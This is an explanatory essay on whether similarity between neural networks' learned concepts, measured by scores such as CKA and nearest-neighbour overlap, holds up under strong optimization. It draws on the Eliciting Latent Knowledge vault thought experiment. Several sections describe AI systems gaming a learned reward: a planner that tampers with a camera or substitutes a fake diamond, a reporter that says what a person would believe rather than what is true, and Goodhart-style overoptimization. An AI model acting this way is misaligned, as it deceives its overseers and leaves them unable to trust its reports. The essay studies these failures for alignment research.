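# Whether the similarity of neural networks' concepts survives strong optimization

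## What is claimed to converge, and what optimization does to it

As a neural network learns from examples, it develops internal patterns of activity that correspond to things in its data, such as dogs, faces or a polite tone. Networks that different teams train separately, often on different data, tend to organize these patterns in similar ways, which is called representational convergence. The best-known version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that networks are converging toward one shared statistical model of the world. Some AI safety researchers find this encouraging because, if many kinds of learner arrive at the same concepts, an advanced AI system may share human concepts too, which would make it much easier for people to specify what they want from it.

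Others worry that the similarity may not survive optimization, because researchers mostly measure it on ordinary photographs and text. A capable system that tries to score well on a learned concept may find unusual cases where its version of the concept differs from the human one, and those cases may then determine what it does.

### Comparing two networks

When a network processes a photograph, each of its artificial neurons takes a numerical value. The list of those values, usually read at one layer, is the network's representation of the photograph. The representation is a point in a space with very many dimensions, and the distances between points determine which inputs the network treats as alike. A learned concept is a rule that takes a representation and returns a label or a score, such as "dog" or "helpful answer, 2.3 out of 5".

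Matching two networks neuron by neuron does not work, because shuffling the neurons in a layer and rewiring the next layer to fit produces a network that computes the same thing. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem with a method from neuroscience. They measure how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compare the two patterns of similarity.

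Mutual nearest neighbors is the easier of the two common scores to picture. For each input, it counts how many of the k closest inputs in one network are also among the k closest in the other. Here is an invented example with four photographs and k = 1.

| Photograph | Nearest in network A | Nearest in network B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf | Wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | Husky | Snowfield | 0 |
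| Snowfield | Lake | Wolf | 0 |
| Lake | Snowfield | Snowfield | 1 |

The score is the average, 0.5. Network B apparently gives more weight to the snow that wolves stand in. A score of 1 means identical neighbors everywhere, and 0 means no overlap. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score automatically rises to 1 as k approaches the size of the collection. With ten neighbors among about a thousand inputs, two unrelated networks would score around 0.01. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared vision models with language models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and reached 0.16. They leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

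Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs, near and far. It takes the table of similarities between inputs in each network, subtracts the averages, and measures how closely the two tables match on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's representations or enlarging them evenly doesn't change the score, but stretching them in one direction does. Kornblith and colleagues intended this. They proved that a score that ignored every reversible linear distortion could not distinguish between networks with at least as many neurons as there are test inputs.

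CKA is a stricter standard than comparing nearest neighbors. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend toward convergence with it, and preferred comparing neighbors partly because it may not matter exactly how far apart two networks place an orange and Bill Gates. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of measure can decide the result. If one network's distances are a distorted version of the other's but keep the same order, every neighbor stays the same, while CKA can fall. A claim that two networks have converged is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

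Both scores also summarize results over a sample of inputs. Testing two networks on a thousand photographs can tell us a lot about how they respond to similar photographs, but almost nothing about how they respond to an input that occurs once in a million.

### Agreement between models and agreement with people

The evidence so far is of agreement between models. The hopeful argument depends on agreement between models and humans, in which an AI system's concept of a dog, or of harm, matches the human concept of the same name. Agreement between models is not yet evidence of this, because networks have things in common that people lack, including similar designs, similar training methods and much of the same internet data. If these favor a shortcut, networks would resemble each other without their concepts being any more human.

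Experiments on errors suggest that this happens. Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same images wrong more often than expected from their accuracy alone. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found higher consistency among convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, than among people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that, on distorted images, people's errors matched other people's more closely than almost any model's did.

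Newer models have narrowed the gap in places. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on tasks from published studies of human perception. On one task, recognizing objects from silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those were as consistent with people in their errors as people are with each other. All four were closed commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. It therefore seems possible in principle for a model to be both accurate and human-like, though models that did well on one task were often unremarkable on another.

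Model size is another reason to distinguish agreement between models from agreement with people. Huh and colleagues report that more capable models agree more with each other. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. It found no relationship between a model's number of parameters and its agreement with the human choices, though the training objective did matter. That result predates today's large models, and on a similar task Athreya and Malladi found that ten of 23 closed models agreed with people more than any of the vision-only or image-text encoders they tested.

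### The diamond in the vault

The example from here on is a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's main component, a predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video rates highly. Most of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the videos.

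The planner searches for plans after which the camera still shows a diamond. Many of these keep the diamond safe, but others that swap in a fake or tamper with the camera can score just as well. This can happen without anything in the system intending to deceive, because the search returns whichever plan scores highest and the score depends on the picture. Extra cameras help until the search finds a plan that gets around them too.

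Yet the missing information is somewhere in the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the screen will keep showing a diamond because a robber has interfered with the camera, its calculation must somehow take the interference into account. Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter", an added output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can provide correct answers for plans simple enough to understand, and they hope the reporter will generalize to the rest.

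Two different reporters would pass that training. One translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match on every plan that people can follow, but differ when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, which is the situation the reporter was meant to handle.

Ontology identification is the task of finding what in an AI's model of the world corresponds to a given human concept. (An ontology here is the set of things a model uses to describe the world.) The task might be easy. For example, a person may think of a diamond as inside a vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the AI tracks what occupies each point in space, and a short program could translate between the two. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, where a person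 would not recognize the AI's internal variables as abstractions at all. Such mismatches are less likely if training reliably produces something close to the human concept, because the AI's model then contains something that corresponds to it.

### Optimization pressure

"The diamond is safe" and "the camera shows a diamond" are usually both true or both false. But if the diamond is gone and a photograph of it is taped over the lens, only the second is true. This is an edge case, an input that is rare in ordinary data and on which two versions of a concept disagree. Optimization pressure is how hard a search pushes toward inputs, outputs or plans that score highly on a learned concept. With enough of it, edge cases can become the usual result.

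The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy in the United Kingdom that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." With AI systems, the measure is a proxy, a learned score that developers optimize in place of what people want. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses helpfulness as an example. People need time and care to judge whether an answer is helpful, so developers train a reward model to predict their judgments, then optimize the prediction.

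The damage can be slight. If the proxy equals the true value plus well-behaved random noise, choosing the top scorer selects partly for lucky noise. On average, the top scorer's true value is then lower than its score, but harder selection still improves the true value. Overoptimization is the stage at which the true value falls as the proxy score rises, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law.

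The simplest optimizer to analyze is best-of-n, which draws n samples from a model and keeps the one that scores highest on the proxy. In the vault, it would draw n plans and carry out the one with the best-rated video. If one plan in a thousand involves tampering, a single draw will almost certainly miss it, but a thousand draws have a 63% chance of including at least one such plan. If tampering produces the best-rated video, best-of-n will then choose a plan that tampers.

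KL divergence puts a number on how far the optimized system has moved from the original. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the optimized system is to produce it than the original was, and average this over the optimized system's outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A filter that passes only a fraction p of the original outputs has a KL divergence of −log p, so a filter that passes one output in a hundred comes to 4.6 nats. For best-of-n the standard formula is

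KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from a single draw can be calculated from ranks. Each possible output has a percentile u under the proxy, from 0 to 1. For a single draw, u is uniform, and for the best of n draws, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000, while 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. Because the number of samples needed grows so steeply, developers who want stronger optimization generally use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, step by step, to raise the score.

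The formula gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, because selection can at most make the model always return the better output. The formula is close to exact when each output is so improbable that n draws seldom repeat one, as with long passages of text.

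A more serious limitation is that a nat of KL divergence doesn't always reflect the same amount of optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization. A system can change a lot in ways that don't affect the score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable way to compare optimization pressure within one method, but a poor way to compare it across methods.

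### Where the pressure acts

Pressure can act on the inputs shown to a concept, on a policy that the concept rewards, or on the representation itself.

A search over inputs changes the input and leaves the network fixed, as when a thief reshapes a piece of glass until a vault's classifier labels it a diamond. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four models on images generated to target them. Even on the images that all the human participants classified the same way, the models' classifications matched theirs only 45% to 55% of the time, which is about chance level.

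A policy is a system's rule for choosing what to output or do. When a learned concept supplies the reward, training moves the policy toward whatever scores highly on that concept, and the people in charge may never see the cases they would have found by searching over inputs. Gao and colleagues study this with language models and learned reward models. The vault's planner is another example, since it chooses among plans by a learned score.

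Further training can also alter the representation underlying a concept. Suppose engineers build an alarm on the activity in the predictor that goes with a real diamond. If they keep training the predictor, that activity may change format and the alarm may no longer track the diamond. Huh and colleagues report a mild case of such drift in CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text. Its representations were unusually similar to those of language models, but became less so after fine-tuning on image classification. Deliberate fitting can instead increase similarity. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), networks with quite distinct geometries became much more alike once the researchers fitted a linear transformation of each network's features to human odd-one-out choices. Similarity that appears only after such a fit is weak evidence that the networks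 had converged on their own.

### Typical cases and worst cases

How much this matters depends on whether we judge a method by how it performs on the systems and inputs we expect to meet (typical-case reasoning) or require it to work in every situation that nobody can rule out (worst-case reasoning).

Christiano and colleagues treat the worst-case approach as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which it would fail. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent or that the method would succeed there, but cannot dismiss the situation as improbable. They use this strict rule because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. They also think the work may go faster this way, since simple imaginary systems are easier to reason about than real ones. Their approach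 doesn't assume that alien concepts are likely, and they grant that large language models may mostly use the same concepts as people.

Typical-case reasoning about the vault concerns how often the predictors people actually train will represent a diamond in a way a person would recognize, and how hard real planners will search. Worst-case reasoning concerns what would guarantee such a representation. Similarity scores from ordinary inputs are evidence about typical cases. The question is whether the similarity survives when a strong optimizer optimizes for one version of a concept. If it survives only up to some amount of optimization, the next question is whether the things people want AI systems to do require more optimization than that.

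## The case from convergence: why agreement in ordinary training counts as evidence

Nobody trains separate networks to agree. A large network could sort photographs or predict text in an enormous number of ways, and if training settled on one arbitrarily, networks from different teams would have little in common internally. They are fairly similar internally, so something they share is probably responsible. The most interesting candidate is the world that produced their data. People learn from that world too, so on this view agreement between models is indirect evidence that they also agree with people.

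Human language supports the same argument. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. That is far too little data to single out one meaning among all the possible ones, so a child must have divided the world into likely candidates before hearing the word. The adults who use the word must have divided the world in much the same way, or the child would usually guess wrong.

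### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues apply their hypothesis to networks with different objectives and even different kinds of input, such as pictures and text. They draw partly on older model-stitching experiments, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned layer. The hybrid would fail if the two networks used incompatible formats, but hybrids of separately trained vision networks can work well. A single linear layer is also enough to connect a vision model to a language model so that the language model can answer questions about pictures.

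Huh and colleagues began their own measurements with 78 vision models. They compared the models' nearest neighbors on photographs of places, and separately counted how many tasks from a standard collection each model did well. The models that did well on the most tasks were also the most alike. They then compared vision models with language models trained only on text, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors among the captions matched a vision model's neighbors among the images. The highest score in this comparison was 0.16.

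They suggest three reasons why this would happen. One is that each additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones can rely on brightness, but fewer representations will work if it must also name the furniture and judge distances. Another is that small networks may be unable to express the best representation, if one exists, and so settle on different approximations, whereas large ones can get close to it. The last is that training favors simple solutions, which would keep large networks from each finding a different complicated way to fit the same data.

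Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealized world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, it ends up with a representation f for which

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

The left side is the inner product, a standard measure of how similar two representations are. The right side is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If each appears in 1% of time windows and they appear together in 0.5%, they occur together 0.005/0.0001 = 50 times as often as they would by chance. The pointwise mutual information is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9.

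The proof requires that each event produce exactly one picture and one caption, and that no two events share a picture or a caption. Pictures and captions then have identical statistics, so a learner that sees only pictures arrives at the same similarities as one that sees only captions. In a small real example, color representations built from which colors occur together in images and color representations built from text both roughly matched the arrangement of colors in human perception.

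Real data violates this condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A caption can't convey everything about watching a total eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. The vault is a more worrying case because two different events, a diamond sitting on its pedestal and a photograph of the diamond taped over the camera lens, produce the same image. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the one distinction the owner cares about.

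Huh and colleagues also concede that narrow systems may do better with shortcuts than with a general model of reality. They acknowledge, too, that AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the representations are alike but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection is mostly about how to state the hypothesis. For the vault, it would be enough if the predictor and its owner shared the concept of a diamond, whatever the explanation.

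### What the models share with brains

A similarity score doesn't show what two networks have in common. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) broke the activity of several dozen vision networks into more than 200,000 dimensions, each a separate direction in which a layer's activity varies across photographs. They tested how well they could predict each dimension's values from the activity of other networks, and then from brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs.

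Most dimensions were unique to one network and had no counterpart in the brain. A small minority appeared in nearly every network, and the brain scans predicted these best. When Chen and Bonner reduced a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions, its measured similarity to the brain barely changed. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, because photographs have regularities that survive even random processing, but these matched the brain much less closely. The human-like part therefore seems to come from learning.

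Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked at what the shared dimensions contain. They gave 162 models 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and reduced each model's table of similarities to 50 dimensions. Each dimension lists how strongly every photograph shows some property, such as being food. They then matched the dimensions of every pair of models and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The scores ran from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model score only about 0.84 for agreement, so the best dimensions reached roughly 64% of what was attainable.

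Human raters then looked at the photographs that scored highest on a sample of the dimensions. They could find no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the latter concerned the kind of object, alone or together with its appearance. Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the part of the macaque brain that handles object recognition (a correlation of 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76).

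This is the best evidence so far that agreement among models extends to people, because the dimensions that the models share are also the ones that people recognize. The effect on behavior was modest, though. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of the human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The private dimensions also contributed as much as the universal ones to each model's overall similarity structure, so an engineer who trains a diamond detector on such a model can't assume that the detector will rely on the shared dimensions.

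The results also do not fit the capacity explanation well. Mahner and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy at classifying images was reliably related to how universal its dimensions were. Further training on human similarity judgments increased universality in eight of the nine models they tested. They caution that people built these models for tasks they find useful, and that the photographs show everyday objects. Agreement could be lower among systems built for other purposes, or on images that nobody has a use for.

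### A guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's. Their answer concerns latents, the unobserved variables a model uses to explain its observations. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Both models assign the same probabilities to the values of X₁ and X₂, but they may use completely different latents.

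A latent mediates between the observations if it accounts for everything they have in common, so that someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁:

P(X₁, X₂ | latent) = P(X₁ | latent) · P(X₂ | latent).

A latent is redundant if you can determine it from any one observation. A natural latent is redundant and also makes the observations independent of each other once you know it. The temperature of a gas is an example when the observations X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. You can determine the temperature from either region, and once you know it, the motions of the molecules in one region don't help you predict those in the other.

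The theorem states that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. In the exact case, Alice can calculate her latent from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same answer, because it is redundant. Because Bob's latent mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed, and so are the two answers. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. So each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

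The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially accounts for everything the two share. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both cases, her latent must be redundant, meaning that it can be recovered from each observation on its own.

Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system. If the person's concept of a diamond is a natural latent, the AI's latents must contain it, even if the AI divides up the world in ways no person would recognize. This is a much stronger result than a similarity score, and it addresses the fear that an advanced system's ontology will lack human concepts.

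The theorem's conditions are demanding. Natural latents don't always exist, and finding the same concept in many models doesn't prove that the concept is a natural latent, because similar training could also explain the match. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide it, and the translation might be too complicated for anyone to find. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the observations in question. In the vault example, people want the AI's help because it can predict the results of plans that they can't follow, so their predictions are least likely to match the AI's for the plans that worry them most.

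The theorem allows for small errors, but these are averages over the whole distribution of observations. The error in mediation is a KL divergence, and the error in redundancy is a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observation. If the latent is as uncertain as a fair coin toss in one case out of a million, that case adds only a millionth of a bit to the redundancy error, so the error can be tiny even if redundancy fails completely in the cases a search might look for.

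### The diamond and its imitation

Wentworth has applied the same reasoning to the vault, treating the frames of the predicted video as the observations. The diamond looks much the same from frame to frame, so its appearance can be recovered from many different frames and explains much of what they have in common. Its appearance is therefore a good candidate for a natural abstraction, as are the diamond's position and the lighting in the room.

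Suppose a plan puts a screen in front of the camera and plays a simulated diamond on it. The real diamond has a tiny scratch, visible in the early frames, and the simulated one doesn't. Before the screen goes up, seeing the scratch in one frame is a reason to expect it in the next, but afterwards it isn't. The early and late frames therefore have different summaries under the predictor's own probabilities, and the diamond on the screen is a different abstraction from the one on the pedestal. This is true even if nobody notices the missing scratch, which makes the approach attractive when people can't follow the plan.

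One practical obstacle is that the calculation mixes the diamond, the walls and the lighting into a single summary, and separating them is an unsolved problem. Another is that a predictor that saves computation might never compute what is happening behind the screen, because it needs to predict only the picture. In that case, researchers would have to extract what it has learned about how objects move and use that to simulate the hidden part of the scene.

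But a careful thief could make a perfect imitation by recording the diamond beforehand and reproducing the scratch, the lighting and the slight movement of the shadows. The early frames would then predict the late ones as well as they would with the real diamond in place, and the same summary would cover both. If we consider only the frames, the one natural abstraction is what the diamond looks like.

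Other kinds of measurement can again distinguish a real diamond from a fake. With a scale under the pedestal, the concept of the diamond has to account for a weight as well as a picture, and the thief has to fake both. Each new kind of measurement makes the concept harder to imitate, and people's concept of a diamond presumably draws on many kinds. But as with extra cameras, this helps only until the search finds a fake that matches everything the system measures.

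Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs whenever there is a diamond or a perfect imitation of one, does it represent "a diamond" or "a diamond or a perfect imitation"? According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the methods behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can't settle such questions, because they measure only which things vary together. Two networks could therefore have a similarity score of 1 and both contain the broader concept. The paper suggests looking at the tasks for which a system uses the representation.

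### Correcting the scores

The measurements have problems even on ordinary inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger networks can look more alike without being so. First, with many neurons per layer and relatively few test inputs, even unrelated random representations get a positive CKA score, which increases with the number of neurons. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so both effects look like convergence.

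Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the data so that images no longer go with their own captions. They repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and take as a threshold the score that such data exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is then

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score falls short of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, for example, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.25.

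Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following Huh and colleagues' original procedure. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbor similarity stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart the neighbors are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

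*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes both the scale and whether exact distances count. The paper therefore compares models by their minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This measure is global but, unlike CKA, ignores exact distances. After calibration, more capable models still had more links in common, but the trend flattened as the links had to match more closely in length. The paper concludes that the overall arrangement is converging along with the neighborhoods.

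In October 2026, Shi and colleagues cast doubt on both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. The tree measure was therefore mostly another count of nearest neighbors.

They also object to the calibration. The CKA score that unrelated layers reach by chance depends on how many directions a layer's activity effectively varies in, and the threshold for a best match tends to follow the layer with the highest chance score. If that threshold rises faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can remove or even reverse a trend even when the networks are unchanged. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, although this family contributed only three sizes. When Shi and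 colleagues fixed the layers in advance instead of searching for the best match, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families they tested.

Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains open, which seems right. This is only a limited defense of the Platonic hypothesis, because normalizing the data differently reversed the trend in one family at a fixed layer. The experiments also weaken the more reassuring explanation that vision and language models put all distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. Shi and colleagues started from the best linear conversion between the two sets of distances and then allowed any distortion that preserved the order, which typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy.

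### Coarse and fine agreement

The remaining agreement about neighbors depends on how fine-grained the comparison is. In a collection of a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbor of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a different good match, such as a caption about the same make of car.

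*Back into Plato's Cave* tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 image–text pairs to 15 million. The overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model and in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Richer captions improved agreement on a separate set of images, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text explains only part of the mismatch. When the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap held steady, which suggests that the two kinds of model have similar representations of broad categories.

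The study also repeated the original comparison with newer language models. Their similarity to vision models leveled off as their performance on reasoning benchmarks rose, though some of the trend remained on measures closer to text prediction.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly due to scale. An image's ten nearest neighbors cover a much smaller area when they are drawn from several million images instead of a thousand, so the larger test measures agreement on finer distinctions. They measured how quickly the overlap shrinks as the collection grows from 256 to 16,384 images. The last column below uses their median slopes to calculate the share of the overlap that would remain if the collection grew tenfold.

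| Models compared | Slope (log overlap against log collection size) | Share left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one language model with different random starts | −0.01 | 98% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 62% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 27% |
| Chance | −1.00 | 10% |

This is a fair correction to the original inference, but it doesn't restore the fine agreement. The vault needs that agreement, because telling a diamond from a good copy is a fine distinction. Comparisons between models that work with the same kind of data are more encouraging. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the very large collections. A predictor that learns from video may have more in common with a person watching the same video than an image model has with a text model. However, shared designs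 and data could also explain the overlaps in the paper.

CKA also blurs coarse and fine agreement. If the test images include dogs, cars and furniture, any competent classifier will group the dogs together and separate them from the cars, and this alone can produce a high score. *Dogs aren't Cars* makes this point with vision models. The models that agreed most under CKA were the ones with the lowest capacity, apparently because they could represent little beyond the broad categories. On a test set of only dog breeds, the agreement from broad categories disappeared and differences between architectures emerged. A high CKA score across many categories may therefore be evidence that two networks can do the same task, but little evidence about whether they do it with the same concepts.

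Agreement doesn't imply being right, either. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA score was 0.897 on problems that most of the models got wrong and 0.830 on problems that most got right. In mathematics, however, agreement was higher on the easier problems. In a separate check, randomly initialized networks scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612, so raw CKA scores of this size are weak evidence that the models have learned the same things. Agreement was also higher on the harder problems by the nearest-neighbor measure, which is less prone to this flaw.

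On ordinary inputs, networks still agree about which things belong to the same broad kind, and those that work with the same kind of data also agree about many of the closest matches. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation based on a statistical model in which each thing has a small set of attributes that are the same for every learner. Each network gives the attributes its own weights and adds some noise because it has learned from limited data. Two things that share many attributes will be close together in any good network, so networks agree about neighbors, but the distances needn't match because the weights differ.

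The noise should be greatest for things a network has seldom seen. Bangachev and colleagues tested this with common English words, whose frequencies are well known, by comparing language models with text embedding models, which represent passages for uses such as search. The models agreed more about frequent words than about rare ones. The pattern was consistent with noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have about ten times as much noise. The test covered only ordinary vocabulary, and a plan to fool the vault's camera could be much further from the training data than an uncommon word is.

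## The worst-case reply: concepts may agree only where they were trained

A search for high-scoring plans can end up a long way from any data on which researchers have compared two networks. This possibility is the basis of the worst-case reply, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers have measured agreement between concepts mostly on ordinary inputs.
2. Many different concepts fit those inputs equally well, including some that differ from the human concept elsewhere.
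3. An optimizer returns whatever scores highest, and very high scores are commonest where the learned concept errs in an input's favor.
4. Agreement on ordinary inputs is therefore not enough reason to trust what a strong optimizer returns.

The argument shows only that measurements on ordinary inputs can't distinguish a concept that matches the human one everywhere from concepts that would fail under optimization. The learned concept might be the matching one, in which case optimizing for it would do no harm.

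Only some errors matter for premise 3. If the vault's planner uses a concept of a safe diamond that wrongly rejects half of the good plans, the planner will still pick a good plan from the other half, and the diamond will stay where it is. If the concept wrongly accepts one kind of fake, the planner may well choose the fake. A very accurate concept can therefore be more dangerous to optimize than a fairly inaccurate one.

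Few people dispute premise 1. Supporters of natural abstractions deny premise 2, because they think the structure of the world singles out certain concepts. Huh and colleagues suggest that each additional task rules out some representations, which is another reason to doubt premise 2. Other critics deny premise 3 for the systems people actually build, which may never search that hard over a learned concept. Someone who reasons about typical cases can accept all three premises but reject the conclusion, arguing that agreement makes a human-like concept likely enough to rely on.

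### Two reporters with the same training score

The two possible reporters in the vault example illustrate premise 2 in detail. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator, which translates the predictor's internal state, and the human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe.

To compare the direct translator with the human simulator, they suppose that the predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the first part of the video and the planned actions, it calculates the probability of each value of every other variable, and reads off the rest of the video. The person has a Bayes net too, with variables such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The direct translator calculates the person's variables from the predictor's. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video from the predictor,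 and runs the person's own reasoning on those.

The human simulator therefore reports what a person would believe, while the direct translator reports what the person should believe, given everything the predictor has inferred. Since people can follow every plan in the training data, both reporters have the same training loss (the penalty for wrong answers), so training doesn't favor either one. If the people who label the examples sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

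Harder training examples help only to a limited extent. Suppose a person operates the vault, tampers with the camera through one of a hundred software flaws, and then labels the example correctly. An observer who checked only other flaws would miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets a worse score. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws is not penalized. It fails only when the AI exploits something no person understands, such as an unknown effect in transistors, and nobody can label those examples.

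Another idea is to penalize complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, but there is a limit to how complicated that makes it. The direct translator can keep getting more complicated as the predictor grows, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favors the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues looked at several other penalties and could not show that any would always work, but they left open whether limiting the reporter's computation might succeed with the right training data.

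Convergence doesn't settle the matter. Training on human labels rewards an accurate model of human beliefs, so separately trained reporters could all be human simulators. They would then agree closely with each other, and with people on every case that people can check.

How complicated the direct translator has to be depends on how the AI's ontology differs from ours. The AI might describe the vault in terms of a more fundamental physics, but Christiano and colleagues think this unlikely and expect translation would be relatively easy in that case. It might instead work at a higher level than people do, for example by predicting social trends from principles about how ideas spread that don't mention any individual's beliefs.

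In the messy mismatches that worry them most, a model might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about particular things, or reason from correlations that together reflect the world well but have no hierarchy. People lack the language to describe such a model, and its reasoning may have no short explanation. The preference for simple solutions that Huh and colleagues expect to drive convergence could then favor the human simulator. However, the evidence for messy mismatches was thin. In 2021, researchers could recognize only some of the computation inside large language models, and the tools they had may have been part of the reason.

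### Why the highest scores can be strange

Premise 3 is close to what the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls edge instantiation. According to *Edge instantiation*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the outcome that maximizes a stated or learned goal tends to be extreme, and people may see it as a very odd example of what they wanted or not an example at all. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, since making each face as small as possible would let it make the most faces.

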